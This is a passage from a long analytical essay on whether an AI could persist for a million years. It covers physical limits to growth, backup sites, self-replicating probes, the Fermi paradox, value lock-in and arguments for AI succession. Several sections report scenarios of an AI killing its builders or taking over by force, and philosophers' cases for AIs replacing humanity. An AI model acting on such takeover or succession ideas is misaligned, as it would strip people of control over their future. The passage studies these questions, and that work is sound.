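so 44 doublings would take an AI from the world's present energy use to the whole output of the Sun. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or roughly tenfold a century, this would take about 1,350 years. If it doubled every year, as Binder thinks an automated economy might at first, it would take 44 years. An AI that stayed on Earth would run out of room after only 13 doublings, which at 2.3% a year is about 400 years.

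To stretch the 44 doublings over a million years, the AI would have to limit growth to about 0.003% a year. It would still be improving, but only by about 0.25% over a human lifetime.

Once an AI was using all the Sun's energy, it would have to go to other stars to get more. Nothing travels faster than light, so the region it could reach would be a sphere whose radius grew at most in proportion to time. The volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius, so after t years of expansion at speed v the AI could have reached a volume of

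(4/3)π(vt)³.

After t years, this volume grows at a rate of 3/t a year, which is 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.0003% after a million. Each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before, as in the research model when E is two-thirds. The volume would double about 30 times between the thousandth year and the millionth. The number of stars within reach would double fewer times, because the galaxy is a fairly flat disc, and after the AI had filled its thickness that number would grow only as the square of time.

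Expanding to more stars would also help research less than adding chips in the same building. If the AI's colonies were 1,000 light years apart, one would have to wait 2,000 years for another to answer a question, so they could work on separate problems but not as a single research team.

Forethought combines the possible gains from better software, more efficient chips and running as many chips as the Sun's entire energy output could power. Together they come to a factor of about 10³², or 106 doublings. Spread evenly over 1,000 years, that would be one doubling every nine or ten years, which is slower than AI has improved so far but still remarkable. Over a million years, it would be one every 9,400 years.

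### Growth that burns out

An AI might not reach these limits smoothly. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic Burnout and Homeostatic Awakening*, argue that a civilisation that keeps growing will either collapse or decide to stop.

The argument starts from research on cities. When a city's population doubles, many of its outputs, such as wages and inventions, more than double, because people have more contact with one another. A typical exponent is about 1.15, which means doubling the population multiplies these outputs by about 2.2. If growth follows the same pattern, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last. Any number of doublings would then fit into about ten times the length of the first, so the demand for energy would head towards infinity in a finite time.

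Cities escape this through innovations that reset the process, such as a new source of energy. But growth is faster after each reset, so the next innovation has to come sooner. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation that has effectively become one global city will eventually need innovations faster than it can produce them, and will burn out. If it sees this coming, it can choose to give up growth for stability. They offer this as a reason we see no alien civilisations.

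The argument is at most suggestive for an AI. It extrapolates from human cities to whole planets, and an AI might innovate much faster than people, although its power stations would still take time to build. Growth could also slow gradually as energy becomes scarce, which is a third possibility. Still, the argument gives a unified AI another reason to stop growing deliberately, besides the fact that stagnation would help it keep its goals, though competing AIs would find it harder to stop.

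### Thinking in a dying universe

Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, proposed that thought could continue for ever, even after the stars have gone out, if thinking beings became steadily colder and slower. He assumed that a being at temperature T thinks at a rate proportional to T but uses power in proportion to T². If T falls with time as t^(−3/4), total thought is proportional to the integral of t^(−3/4), which grows without limit, while total energy use is proportional to the integral of t^(−3/2), which stays finite.

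Very cold machines can't shed heat fast enough for this to work, so Dyson added long periods of hibernation in which they would cool down. He calculated that a society as complex as humanity could think for ever on less energy than the Sun gives out in a day.

Dyson assumed that the expansion of the universe would not speed up. In 1998 astronomers discovered that it was speeding up, and Krauss and Starkman (2000) argued in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* that his scheme fails as a result. Distant galaxies will move permanently out of reach, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. An accelerating universe also never cools to absolute zero, which limits how cold a machine can be when it gets rid of heat. Each thought therefore uses at least a minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts. They also pointed out that a hibernating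 machine needs an alarm clock, which uses energy.

A later proposal is to make the amount of thought as large as possible, given that it is finite. Landauer's minimum is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit will take less energy when the universe is colder. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie*, calculated that a civilisation could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing if it saved its energy for the distant future, so it would make sense for it to shut down almost everything and wait.

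Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) replied that waiting gains nothing. The proposal assumes that a computer must discard unwanted information by releasing heat into cold space. But the universe is now full of matter that is far from its most disordered state, and a computer can erase its errors by making some of this matter more disordered. Each bit erased uses up one bit of order, whatever the temperature of space. This seems to answer the original argument, which lacked a detailed model of how waiting would produce the gain.

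Neither dispute matters for an AI that lasts only a million years, because the background temperature of space will fall by less than 0.01% in that time.

### Whether there is always something left to improve

Even with physical limits on computing, an AI might not run out of things to discover. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks technology, at least, will be more or less finished one day. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines technological maturity as close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that are feasible. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he conjectured that if research never effectively stops, it will eventually provide every important basic capability that any technology could.

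A machine with a fixed job can plausibly improve only so far. A solar panel that turns a quarter of the sunlight into electricity can never become more than four times as efficient. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the long-term future, makes a related point about whole economies in *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, which would mean several economies as large as today's for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow down within that time.

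Dyson took the opposite view about knowledge. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question even about whole numbers. Some questions will remain open however many axioms mathematicians add, so mathematics is inexhaustible. Dyson hoped physics would be too. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that explanations can keep improving without limit because every solution raises new problems.

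Design and culture also offer more possibilities than any AI could explore. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10⁴⁴³¹ ways to fill a page of 3,000 characters. Nearly all are gibberish, but an AI could spend a million years writing books without repeating itself.

An AI could keep finding new things and still rarely improve. Suppose it tests the same number of new designs every year, and each is as likely as any other to be the best so far. The nth design then has a 1/n chance of setting a record. Between year 1,000 and year one million, the AI would test 999 times as many designs as in its first thousand years, but the expected number of records would be only about seven (the natural logarithm of 1,000), whether it tested ten designs a year or ten billion.

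That calculation is too pessimistic about real engineering, because engineers build on their best designs instead of starting again each time. Trying out steam engines at random would never have led anyone to the electric motor. A new branch of physics might also make possible technologies that no one can currently imagine. But each such discovery would probably lead to another burst of improvement and then another plateau. For improvement to stay even roughly steady, discoveries of similar importance would have to keep coming for as long as the AI lasted.

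An AI could therefore reasonably expect, at most, to keep gaining resources and knowledge over a million years. It could still be settling new stars and proving new theorems at the end of that time, and it could solve new problems as its ores ran out or its climate changed. But its ability to think and build would probably come close to its final level within the first few thousand years, and perhaps within the first hundred. The main exception is an AI whose research keeps getting harder, like the one in the table with E at 0.5. That AI would keep becoming more capable for millions of years, but so slowly that it might have trouble detecting the improvement.

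## Spreading beyond Earth, and why no such machines are seen

Even an AI that had almost stopped improving would have a good reason to leave Earth. A supervolcano can ruin one planet without affecting another, and other stars will keep shining after the Sun has engulfed the Earth. An AI with a complete industry in each of several places would survive unless it lost all of them before it could rebuild any.

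If machines can spread like this, some may have done so already. Our galaxy is about ten billion years old, so an alien civilisation could have built a lasting AI long before there were people. Nobody has seen any sign of one. This is a version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when they have had so much time and so many planets. The lack of any sign is also the closest thing we have to a test of whether AIs outlast their builders.

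### How separate sites lower the hazard

Complete industries can back one another up in the same way as Finnveden's five copies of a file. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, give the general rule. If each of N sites independently has a chance μ of failing in some period, the chance that all of them fail in it is

μ^N.

Suppose each site has a 10% chance of failing per century, and the surviving sites can replace it within that century. The last column of the table adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of a disaster that hits every site at once.

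| Sites | Chance per century that all fail independently | Chance of lasting a million years | The same, with a shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10^458 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 99.9999% | 37% |

A few independent sites provide a lot of safety. At these odds, three sites give a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years, six give the same chance of lasting a million years, and nine a billion. But with the shared danger, adding sites cannot raise the chance of lasting a million years above 37%. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared dangers to be the main risk in practice.

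Distance also reduces the benefit of spreading. The survivors might well replace a lost base on the Moon within a century. But if the sites are ten light years apart and ships travel at 1% of the speed of light, help takes 1,000 years to arrive. A site with a 10% risk per century has a 65% chance of failing in that time. The AI would then need about 27 sites instead of six for a 99% chance of lasting a million years.

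### Dangers that would reach every site

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) sorts disasters by how far they could spread. Eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear wars stay on one planet, while a supernova might affect several star systems. Only a few dangers, including hostile self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, might destroy a civilisation that filled a galaxy. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light. JordanStone guesses there is a 50% chance that the laws of physics allow it.

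The most obvious danger that an AI's sites would share is their software. A bad update could travel between stars by radio, and a flaw in the original design would already be at every site. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that if unaligned AGI affects one planet, it will likely affect them all. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, questions this, because a misaligned AI can't reach another world by radio unless something there receives it. But an AI civilisation that shared its improvements would have receivers at every site. It could run different software at each site, but then the sites might develop different goals and become rivals.

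A larger civilisation also has more places where a galaxy-wide disaster could start. Suppose each site has the same 10% risk as before, plus a chance ν of 1 in 10 million per century of causing a disaster that destroys every site. The total risk per century is roughly

μ^N + Nν.

The risk is lowest with seven sites, at about 1 in 1.25 million. With a million sites it is back to about 10%, no better than with one. An AI could avoid this increase by making most of its sites too simple to cause such a disaster, or by guarding them all closely, which is hard across light years.

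### Sending probes to every galaxy in reach

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated the energy needed to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy a civilisation could still reach. They concluded that a civilisation capturing nearly all the light of one star could collect this energy in about six hours.

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines would build the swarm from the planet Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. They would use a tenth of the power to launch material into space, where it would take five years to become working collectors. These would power more mining, so the work would speed up. The machines would use up the whole planet in just over 31 years, removing most of it in the last four. Half of Mercury's mass could surround the Sun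 with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

The part of each probe that copies itself, the replicator, would weigh 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this figure by looking at living things. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and each can build a tree that makes more acorns. Large fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns, would get the probes up to speed, so the probes would need rockets only for slowing down. The mass at launch is

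m₀ = m₁[(1 + v)/(1 − v)]^(1/(2u)),

where m₁ is the mass that arrives, v is the cruising speed and u is the speed of the rocket's exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light. A nuclear fission rocket has a u of about 0.04. To stop from half the speed of light, it needs about a million times the mass that arrives, or 31 tonnes for a 30-gram replicator.

| Way of slowing down | Launch mass | Speed, compared with light | Galaxies in reach | Probes launched | Time to collect the energy |
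|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No main rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

The probes in the last row rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for very distant galaxies.

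Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the most vulnerable. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. They estimate that about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and they allow for 40. The number rises exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would require about 700 trillion probes. Launch mass is almost as sensitive to rocket efficiency. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, its launch mass would rise from 31 tonnes to nearly 10,000.

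The weight of the replicator matters less. Even with a 500-tonne replicator, collecting the energy would take between about 750 and 11,400 years, which is short for an AI that lasts a million years. Complete closure is a more basic assumption, and no machine has yet achieved it. The probes would also have to work after flights of up to billions of years, and Marinko has doubts about how their materials would age.

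### How long it would take to cross the galaxy

Travel within our own galaxy is much easier. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe moving at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) calculates that getting a 10-kilogram probe to that speed would take 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what a large power station generates in half a day. He also argues that the probes would not need to copy themselves perfectly. If each successful probe led to two or three more, there could be a million to a billion of them within a few million years.

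Copying and exploring add to the travel time. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart estimated that colonising the galaxy would take between one million and 100 million years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* gives a range of 4 million to 300 million years, based on Hart, the physicist Frank Tipler and others.

*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) simulates much slower probes, which start at about the speed of Voyager, 0.003% of the speed of light, and explore a region of 200,000 stars. A single probe takes around ten billion years under its own power, while self-replicating probes take five to ten million years. If the self-replicating probes also gain speed by swinging round the stars they pass, they take about a million years.

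The region is roughly 190 light years across. If the time grows in proportion to distance, the fastest method would take about half a billion years to cover the whole galaxy. The simulation optimistically assumes that the probes copy themselves perfectly without stopping, and that each one always has the destinations of all the others. Still, half a billion years is only about 5% of the galaxy's age, and the probes travel at a speed that people have already reached.

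### What an empty sky can rule out

Tipler argued in 1980 that no other intelligent beings exist, because if they did, their self-replicating probes would already be here. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* estimates that between 100 and 100 billion probes should be in our Solar System today. It multiplies the number of societies that have ever existed, including colonies, by the share that send out probes, the number of missions each starts and the fraction of stars each mission reaches. It also points out that probes can carry on after the society that launched them has died, so Tipler's argument applies directly to an AI that outlasts its builders.

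The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because mutated copies might consume the galaxy. But their argument explains the absence of probes only if every civilisation is wise. Ivliev thinks a cautious AI would build probes that replicate slowly and under control.

Suppose N civilisations arose early enough and close enough for their machines to have reached us. Let p be the chance that each left a lasting, expanding AI that we would have noticed. If these chances are independent, the probability of seeing none is

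(1 − p)^N.

Estimates of the number of civilisations rarely fall below 10,000, according to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. If there were 10,000, and each had a 1% chance of producing machines that we would see, the chance of our seeing none would be about 1 in 10^44. For even odds of seeing none, each civilisation's chance of producing them would have to be about 0.007%. If there was only one earlier civilisation, its chance could be 50% and we would still have even odds of seeing none. If there were no earlier civilisations, a civilisation's chance of producing such machines could be anything.

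How strongly an empty sky counts against lasting AI depends on how common we already thought civilisations were. Suppose p, the chance that a civilisation builds a lasting AI we could see, is equally likely to be 50% or 0.001%, and N, the number of other civilisations, is equally likely to be 10,000 or zero. After we see an empty sky, the probability that p is 50% falls from 50% to about 34%. If we had started out 90% sure that N was zero, it would fall only to about 48%.

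A low p would not show that AIs fail to last. A civilisation has to build a self-sufficient AI, the AI has to last and expand, and we have to be able to notice it. If each of these four steps has a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, p is 0.01%. With 10,000 civilisations, we would then have a 37% chance of seeing none, even though one in ten self-sufficient AIs lasted.

### If there are few or no other civilisations

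The simplest explanation is that nobody else has built an AI. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this should not surprise us. In Ivliev's summary, we are so uncertain about the biology that we could plausibly be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe.

There can be a large chance that we are alone in the galaxy even when the average estimate of the number of other civilisations is high. Suppose the expected number is equally likely to be a million or one in a million. The average is 500,000, which makes it look very strange that we see no sign of them, but there is about an even chance that we have the galaxy to ourselves. People often miss this because they multiply together single best guesses for each step from a lifeless planet to a civilisation.

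Armstrong and Sandberg make this explanation harder to accept by pointing out that machines could also have come from other galaxies. Probes travelling at half the speed of light that left two billion years ago could have arrived from about 2.6 million of them. If only one galaxy in a hundred had produced a suitable civilisation, N would be about 26,000. For the explanation to hold, civilisations must therefore be much rarer than if machines could come only from the Milky Way. That is still quite possible, since nobody knows how often life begins, even to within a factor of a few million.

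If this explanation is right, the empty sky tells us nothing about whether AIs last, because there has been no earlier AI to observe.

### If the expanders are too far away to see yet

Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed in 2021 that expanding civilisations exist, but we are unlikely to see them before they are almost here. Their paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, starts from the fact that many stars will shine for trillions of years, so if civilisations could arise at any time, most would arise much later than ours. But if expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for new ones, any civilisation that arises on its own has to be early.

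Such expanders would be hard to see because they travel almost as fast as their own light. If they start d light years away and expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, the time between our first chance to see them and their arrival is

d(1/v − 1) years.

If a civilisation started expanding from a billion light years away at half the speed of light, we could see it for a billion years before it reached us. At 99% of the speed of light, we could see it for only about ten million years. Hanson and his colleagues estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe and that we could meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

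We also could not have evolved in a region that expanders had already taken over and rebuilt, so any young civilisation would find its own neighbourhood empty. This makes the lack of machines near us weaker evidence than it first appears.

This explanation supports the possibility of long-lasting AI, because civilisations that expand for hundreds of millions of years have found a way to last, probably with machines. However, it relies on a model with only three adjustable quantities and assumes that we are fairly typical of the civilisations in it.

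### If AI ends civilisations without outlasting them

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) suggests that AI usually destroys a civilisation before it can settle other planets. This is the explanation that counts most directly against such machines persisting. AI is mostly computing and can improve quickly, while settling space is slow and difficult. Garrett concludes that a technical civilisation typically lasts only 100 to 200 years.

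He puts this into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations are sending radio signals at any one time. With optimistic values for the other terms, it reduces to

number of civilisations ≈ 0.01 × L,

where L is how long each one lasts in years. If L is 100 to 200, there are only one or two in the galaxy at a time, and our telescopes could easily miss them.

That explains a lack of radio signals better than a lack of machines. The factor of 0.01 means that a new civilisation appears about once a century, which would give 50 million civilisations over five billion years. For an even chance that none of them left an expanding AI we would notice, p would have to be about one in 72 million.

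Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilisation. In one, armies hand decisions to AI and a nuclear war destroys both the people and the machines. In the other, a superintelligent AI kills its builders, perhaps with an engineered virus. But Garrett finds it hard to imagine that such an AI would still need its builders, and he says machines would be especially well suited to space travel. He gives no separate reason why it would then stop. The dependence argument from AI Impacts could explain it if nearly every AI killed its builders before it could survive without them, but it is hard to believe that this happened 50 million times with almost no exceptions.

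In *Longevity Is the Key Factor in the Search for Technosignatures* (2021), the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Milan Ćirković distinguish the lifespan of a civilisation from that of its technosignatures. A technosignature is any sign of technology that astronomers could detect, and it can far outlast the civilisation that made it. Balbi and Ćirković simulated technosignatures with a range of durations across the galaxy and found that we are likely to detect only the longest-lasting kinds.

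Suppose every civilisation sends radio signals for 200 years, and one in 1,000 leaves machines that remain visible for a billion years. At any moment there would be about 5,000 times as many sets of abandoned machines as civilisations sending signals. So if AIs often outlast their builders, the first alien technology we find will probably have no living makers. This would hold even if civilisations are as short-lived as Garrett suggests, unless their machines stopped too.

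### If the machines last but stay at home

An AI might last for millions of years without leaving its own star. Ivliev discusses a proposal by the astrophysicist Sergei Popov that civilisations will leave more and more decisions to AI, and that a rational AI will see no point in expanding across the galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev disagrees because he thinks a few distant outposts would take so few resources, and be so useful as a safeguard, that a rational AI would build them.

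Armstrong and Sandberg object that staying at home would have to be almost universal. A single religious group or band of fugitives might be able to launch probes by itself. Even a government that wanted the universe left alone might send out probes first to stop anyone else from settling it.

This objection is weaker for a dominant institution, which could stop anyone from leaving. If most lasting AIs are the unified, stagnant kind that Forethought is most confident about, we could be seeing no such machines because the most durable ones expand the least.

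An AI that stayed in its own system could survive the gradual brightening of its star for a long time. Ellery describes a proposal to move the Earth outwards by repeatedly steering a large asteroid past Earth and Jupiter. It would take about a million passes, one every 6,000 years, to move the Earth roughly as far out as Mars. This would not help once the Sun had become a white dwarf, so the AI would eventually have to leave to survive.

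In other theories, civilisations expand but stop early because they use up their resources or their colonies fail to found new ones. Ellery objects that these theories are about populations looking for room to live. A probe sent to explore needs only enough material to copy itself, so it could keep going where settlers would stop. None of these theories rules out a long-lived AI at home, though a civilisation's collapse from lack of resources would be evidence against one.

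### If nobody has looked in the right place

Astronomers have searched for large structures, but not very thoroughly for small machines. A Dyson swarm, a group of energy collectors surrounding a star, would give off waste heat as infrared light. Ellery notes that searches of data from two infrared satellites, IRAS and ISO, found no such swarms, although the dust around young stars and red giants can look similar. These results are evidence against AIs that build Dyson swarms, but little evidence against a 10-kilogram probe parked on an asteroid.

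Even large-scale expansion might be hard to notice. Armstrong and Sandberg think that probes arriving in our galaxy could build collectors around one star, or on a few planets, and quietly send copies to the rest of the galaxy. If an early civilisation did this, its probes might still be here, preventing others from expanding. They would have persisted very successfully, but almost any observation would be compatible with their presence.

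Ellery proposes a way to look for self-replicating probes. He argues that such a probe would need metals and power, and that the Moon would be a good place to manufacture copies. Signs of mining on an asteroid would be hard to tell from natural processes, but on the Moon a probe could build nuclear reactors from local material. Fission leaves unusual mixtures of isotopes, so Ellery suggests measuring the ratios of thorium-232 to neodymium-144 and to barium-137. These isotopes would remain for billions of years, long after the reactor had fallen apart.

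He also suggests that a probe might have left something in return for the materials it took, buried with asteroid metals where only a technically advanced species would find it. His example is a universal constructor, a self-copying machine like von Neumann's. This idea depends on a guess about how aliens would behave, whereas the isotope search assumes only that there was a reactor.

Finding nothing would mean little until people had examined a good deal of the Moon. Finding the remains of a reactor would show that machines had reached the Solar System, but not that they had lasted. A probe that still worked after a million years there would be direct evidence that machines can last that long.

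## What a lasting AI would mean for the long-run future

Even if machines can last for a million years, we don't know what they would do with the time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists five claims about what will happen to intelligent life in the very long run. The table matches each claim to a position on whether an AI would last.

| Claim | Position that fits it best |
|---|---|
| Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years | Any, since an AI could outlast people or stop soon after them |
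| Natural selection will make intelligent life spread through space and evolve to reproduce as successfully as it can | Competition turns the AI into something else |
| Moral reflection will lead intelligent life to one higher goal, such as making all creatures happy | The AI lasts and keeps learning |
| Nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent life will do in the next 1,000 years | The AI lasts, but its goals keep drifting |
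| Many kinds of society could stay stable for millions of years, so early events decide which one does | The AI lasts and keeps its goals |

Forethought defends the last claim. It thinks permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but accepts that there are reasonable arguments for the outcomes in the first three. Some of the claims could be true together. For example, many kinds of society might be able to last, even if selection made one outcome far more likely than the others.

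Forethought accepts that if there are moral truths any careful thinker would eventually find, institutions that kept studying philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way. Only those that refused to study it would keep their different values. It would then hardly matter who built a lasting AI, as long as it never stopped thinking about ethics. But nobody knows whether moral reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions, and a stagnant AI, the kind most likely to last, is also the least likely to find out.

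### Why lasting effects raise the stakes

*Visualizations of the significance - persistence - contingency framework* explains one way to compare actions, using the city of Oslo as an example. Paying for everyone's flu vaccines would probably do more good than spending the same money on snow sculptures, but either effect would likely be over by the end of winter. The size of the effect is its significance, and the time it takes to fade is its persistence. Contingency depends on whether the same thing would have happened anyway.

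Suppose a choice makes the world better by an amount v every year until the effect ends, and the chance of its ending is h a year. The expected total benefit is

v/h.

If h is 1%, the choice is worth 100 years of benefit. If h is one in a million, it is worth a million years, or 10,000 times as much.

This only helps if we can tell which choice is better. If we judge correctly with probability p, and a mistake does as much harm as a correct choice does good, the expected total is (2p − 1)v/h. At p = 50% this is zero, however long the effect lasts. But at p = 51%, a million-year effect is still worth 20,000 years of benefit, 200 times as much as a century-long effect that we are certain is good.

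The result also depends on whether the distant future counts as much as the present. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that it does. They conclude that the effect on the long-run future is often the most important feature of our actions, since an astronomical number of people could live in the future. If each year instead counts 1% less than the one before, the total is v/(h + 0.01), and the million-year effect is worth only twice as much as the century-long one.

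### Whether early influence washes out

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues against the common objection that later events will erase the effects of nearly everything we do now. People who raise this objection often make an exception for human extinction, because it is permanent.

He does not think that civilisation's constant flux so far tells us much about its future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, then settles in one slot. Civilisation could settle too, once AI lets leaders avoid death and choose the values of the next generation.

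MacAskill's most unsettling example is the design of new minds. A dictator who could choose the preferences of every new citizen would have their sincere support, so he would not need surveillance to detect secret opposition. MacAskill also mentions Max Planck's view that science advances when older scientists die and people with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society that copied its present values into every new mind would stop making moral progress.

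People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A zealot who could edit his own mind might choose to remain certain of his religion no matter what evidence he later saw, and might also make himself never want to undo the change.

An early event can matter for a very long time even if nothing stays the same. Suppose the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligent AI. That country's system of government might later change completely, but the long-run future might still depend on which country had become dominant.

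MacAskill suggests that a government could build up its stability in stages, as the founders in *AGI and Lock-in* would, first for ten years, then for another twenty, then another forty. After 17 rounds, it would have lasted 1.3 million years. If each round had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all 17 would be 17%, compared with 84% if each round had a 99% chance. So the method works only if the government gets very good at extending its stability early on.

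MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. He makes a good case that some early effects could last, but it is less clear that we can predict which would be good.

The objection is strongest if competition keeps changing the AI. An AI taught to protect forests and one taught to make money might have very similar descendants after 100,000 years, because only the fastest-growing versions of either would be left. MacAskill's best reply is that competition may end. If settled star systems are as easy to defend as Hanson expects, how settlers first divided the stars would matter for as long as the stars did. But the settlers would still have to keep their values from drifting.

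### Whether the AI would continue human history

An AI that outlasted humanity might be our successor or only a remnant of our civilisation, depending partly on how humanity disappeared.

An AI could outlast humanity without wronging anyone, for example if a plague killed everybody and the machines kept running. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of experts' opinions about AI risk, includes the hopeful argument that machines could carry life from Earth, and a human legacy, to other worlds. They could also keep human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule. That would preserve something of humanity, but storing knowledge that nobody reads does not continue a culture.

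John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that our lives would mean more if human-like lives went on in the universe after we die, which he calls a "collective afterlife". AIs that made friends, argued and remembered us might provide one, but a network of automatic power stations would not, even if it ran for a million years.

Some people might also survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that civilisation could collapse without humans going extinct, because people live all over the world and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. The AI would then have outlasted its builders' civilisation but not their species. It could help the survivors rebuild, in which case human history would continue in the ordinary way, or it could stop them.

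An AI that took over by force would also inherit a great deal from people. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that even an AI with goals its designers did not intend would probably share many human concepts of what is valuable, since it would have learned them from human writing. Learning our ideas would not make it a member of our society, however. Some of those ideas would survive in the AI, but by taking over, it would have ended our say in what happened to them.

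An AI that outlasts its builders has the strongest claim to continue their civilisation if they chose it as their successor. In 2025 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was up to us whether we saw AIs as our offspring and took pride in what they did, or as strangers and were horrified. Patel replied that kinship does not settle the matter, because the Nazis were human and we would be very worried about giving power to the next generation if we expected it to be full of Nazis.

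It also matters who chooses the successor. Forethought's handover needs the agreement of most of the world's economic and military powers, which could leave billions of people without a say. They might see little difference between a successor their government chose and one that took over by force.

### The case for welcoming a successor

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should eventually let AIs replace us. He assumes people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes it will be fairly easy to leave out our worst traits, such as cruelty, prejudice and physical decline.

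He then argues from a principle most people accept: we should not make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves. It would be wrong, for example, to keep warming the climate for profit. This is true even though a different policy would lead to different people being born, so nobody in the warmer world would have been better off under that policy. Shiller thinks that if we have this duty, we must also have reason to make future generations much better off when doing so requires little sacrifice from us. He finds no good way to accept one and reject the other.

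Shiller argues that if AIs could live much better lives than people do, and with fewer resources, we should give the resources to them. He does not want anybody to be forced into this or to die early. Instead, people would have fewer children or none. If each generation were half the size of the last, a population of eight billion would fall to one person in about 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years.

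Shiller answers several objections. One is that struggle and failure make life meaningful. He replies that we could give the AIs whatever flaws would benefit them. Another is that we could improve people instead. He expects designing a new mind to be easier than repairing an evolved one, and points out that people would still need farmland. A third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He thinks AIs could be far more varied than we are, and that a few small human communities could remain.

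Shiller's conclusion depends heavily on the AIs lasting. He says the case is stronger if the good lives go on forever, because each new generation adds to the benefit. If the machines broke down a century after the last person died, the plan would have ended both human and AI life. If competition changed them, the kindness their designers gave them might disappear within a few thousand years. So besides his two stated assumptions, he must also assume that the AIs can look after themselves and will stay much as we made them.

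Sutton thinks that succession is inevitable, whether by AI or by people whose minds AI has enhanced. He argues that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The first premise would be false if a dominant institution ever formed. He encourages people to feel good about succession. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but AIs will be able to design their successors, and he considers this change one of the great transitions in the history of the universe.

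Patel agreed with all four steps but did not share Sutton's optimism. He gave the example of Russia in the 1900s, where someone might well have thought that the tsar was ruling badly and the country needed change, but should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. Sutton accepted that some possible outcomes are bad, and thought it very important that change be voluntary.

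Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes "AI successionists" who met in New York in September 2025 and think it is wrong even to try to give AIs human values. The heads of AI companies do not usually talk like this. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in a post that his company wanted to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them" (quoted in Torres, *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, 2026).

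### What a good successor would have to be like

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for successors whose goals we did not choose. Suppose we could either hand the world to a particular AI or take a gamble with a 90% chance of building an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. The AI is a good successor if we should prefer to hand it the world. If extinction has zero value, the future under this AI must be at least 90% as good as the future with an aligned AI.

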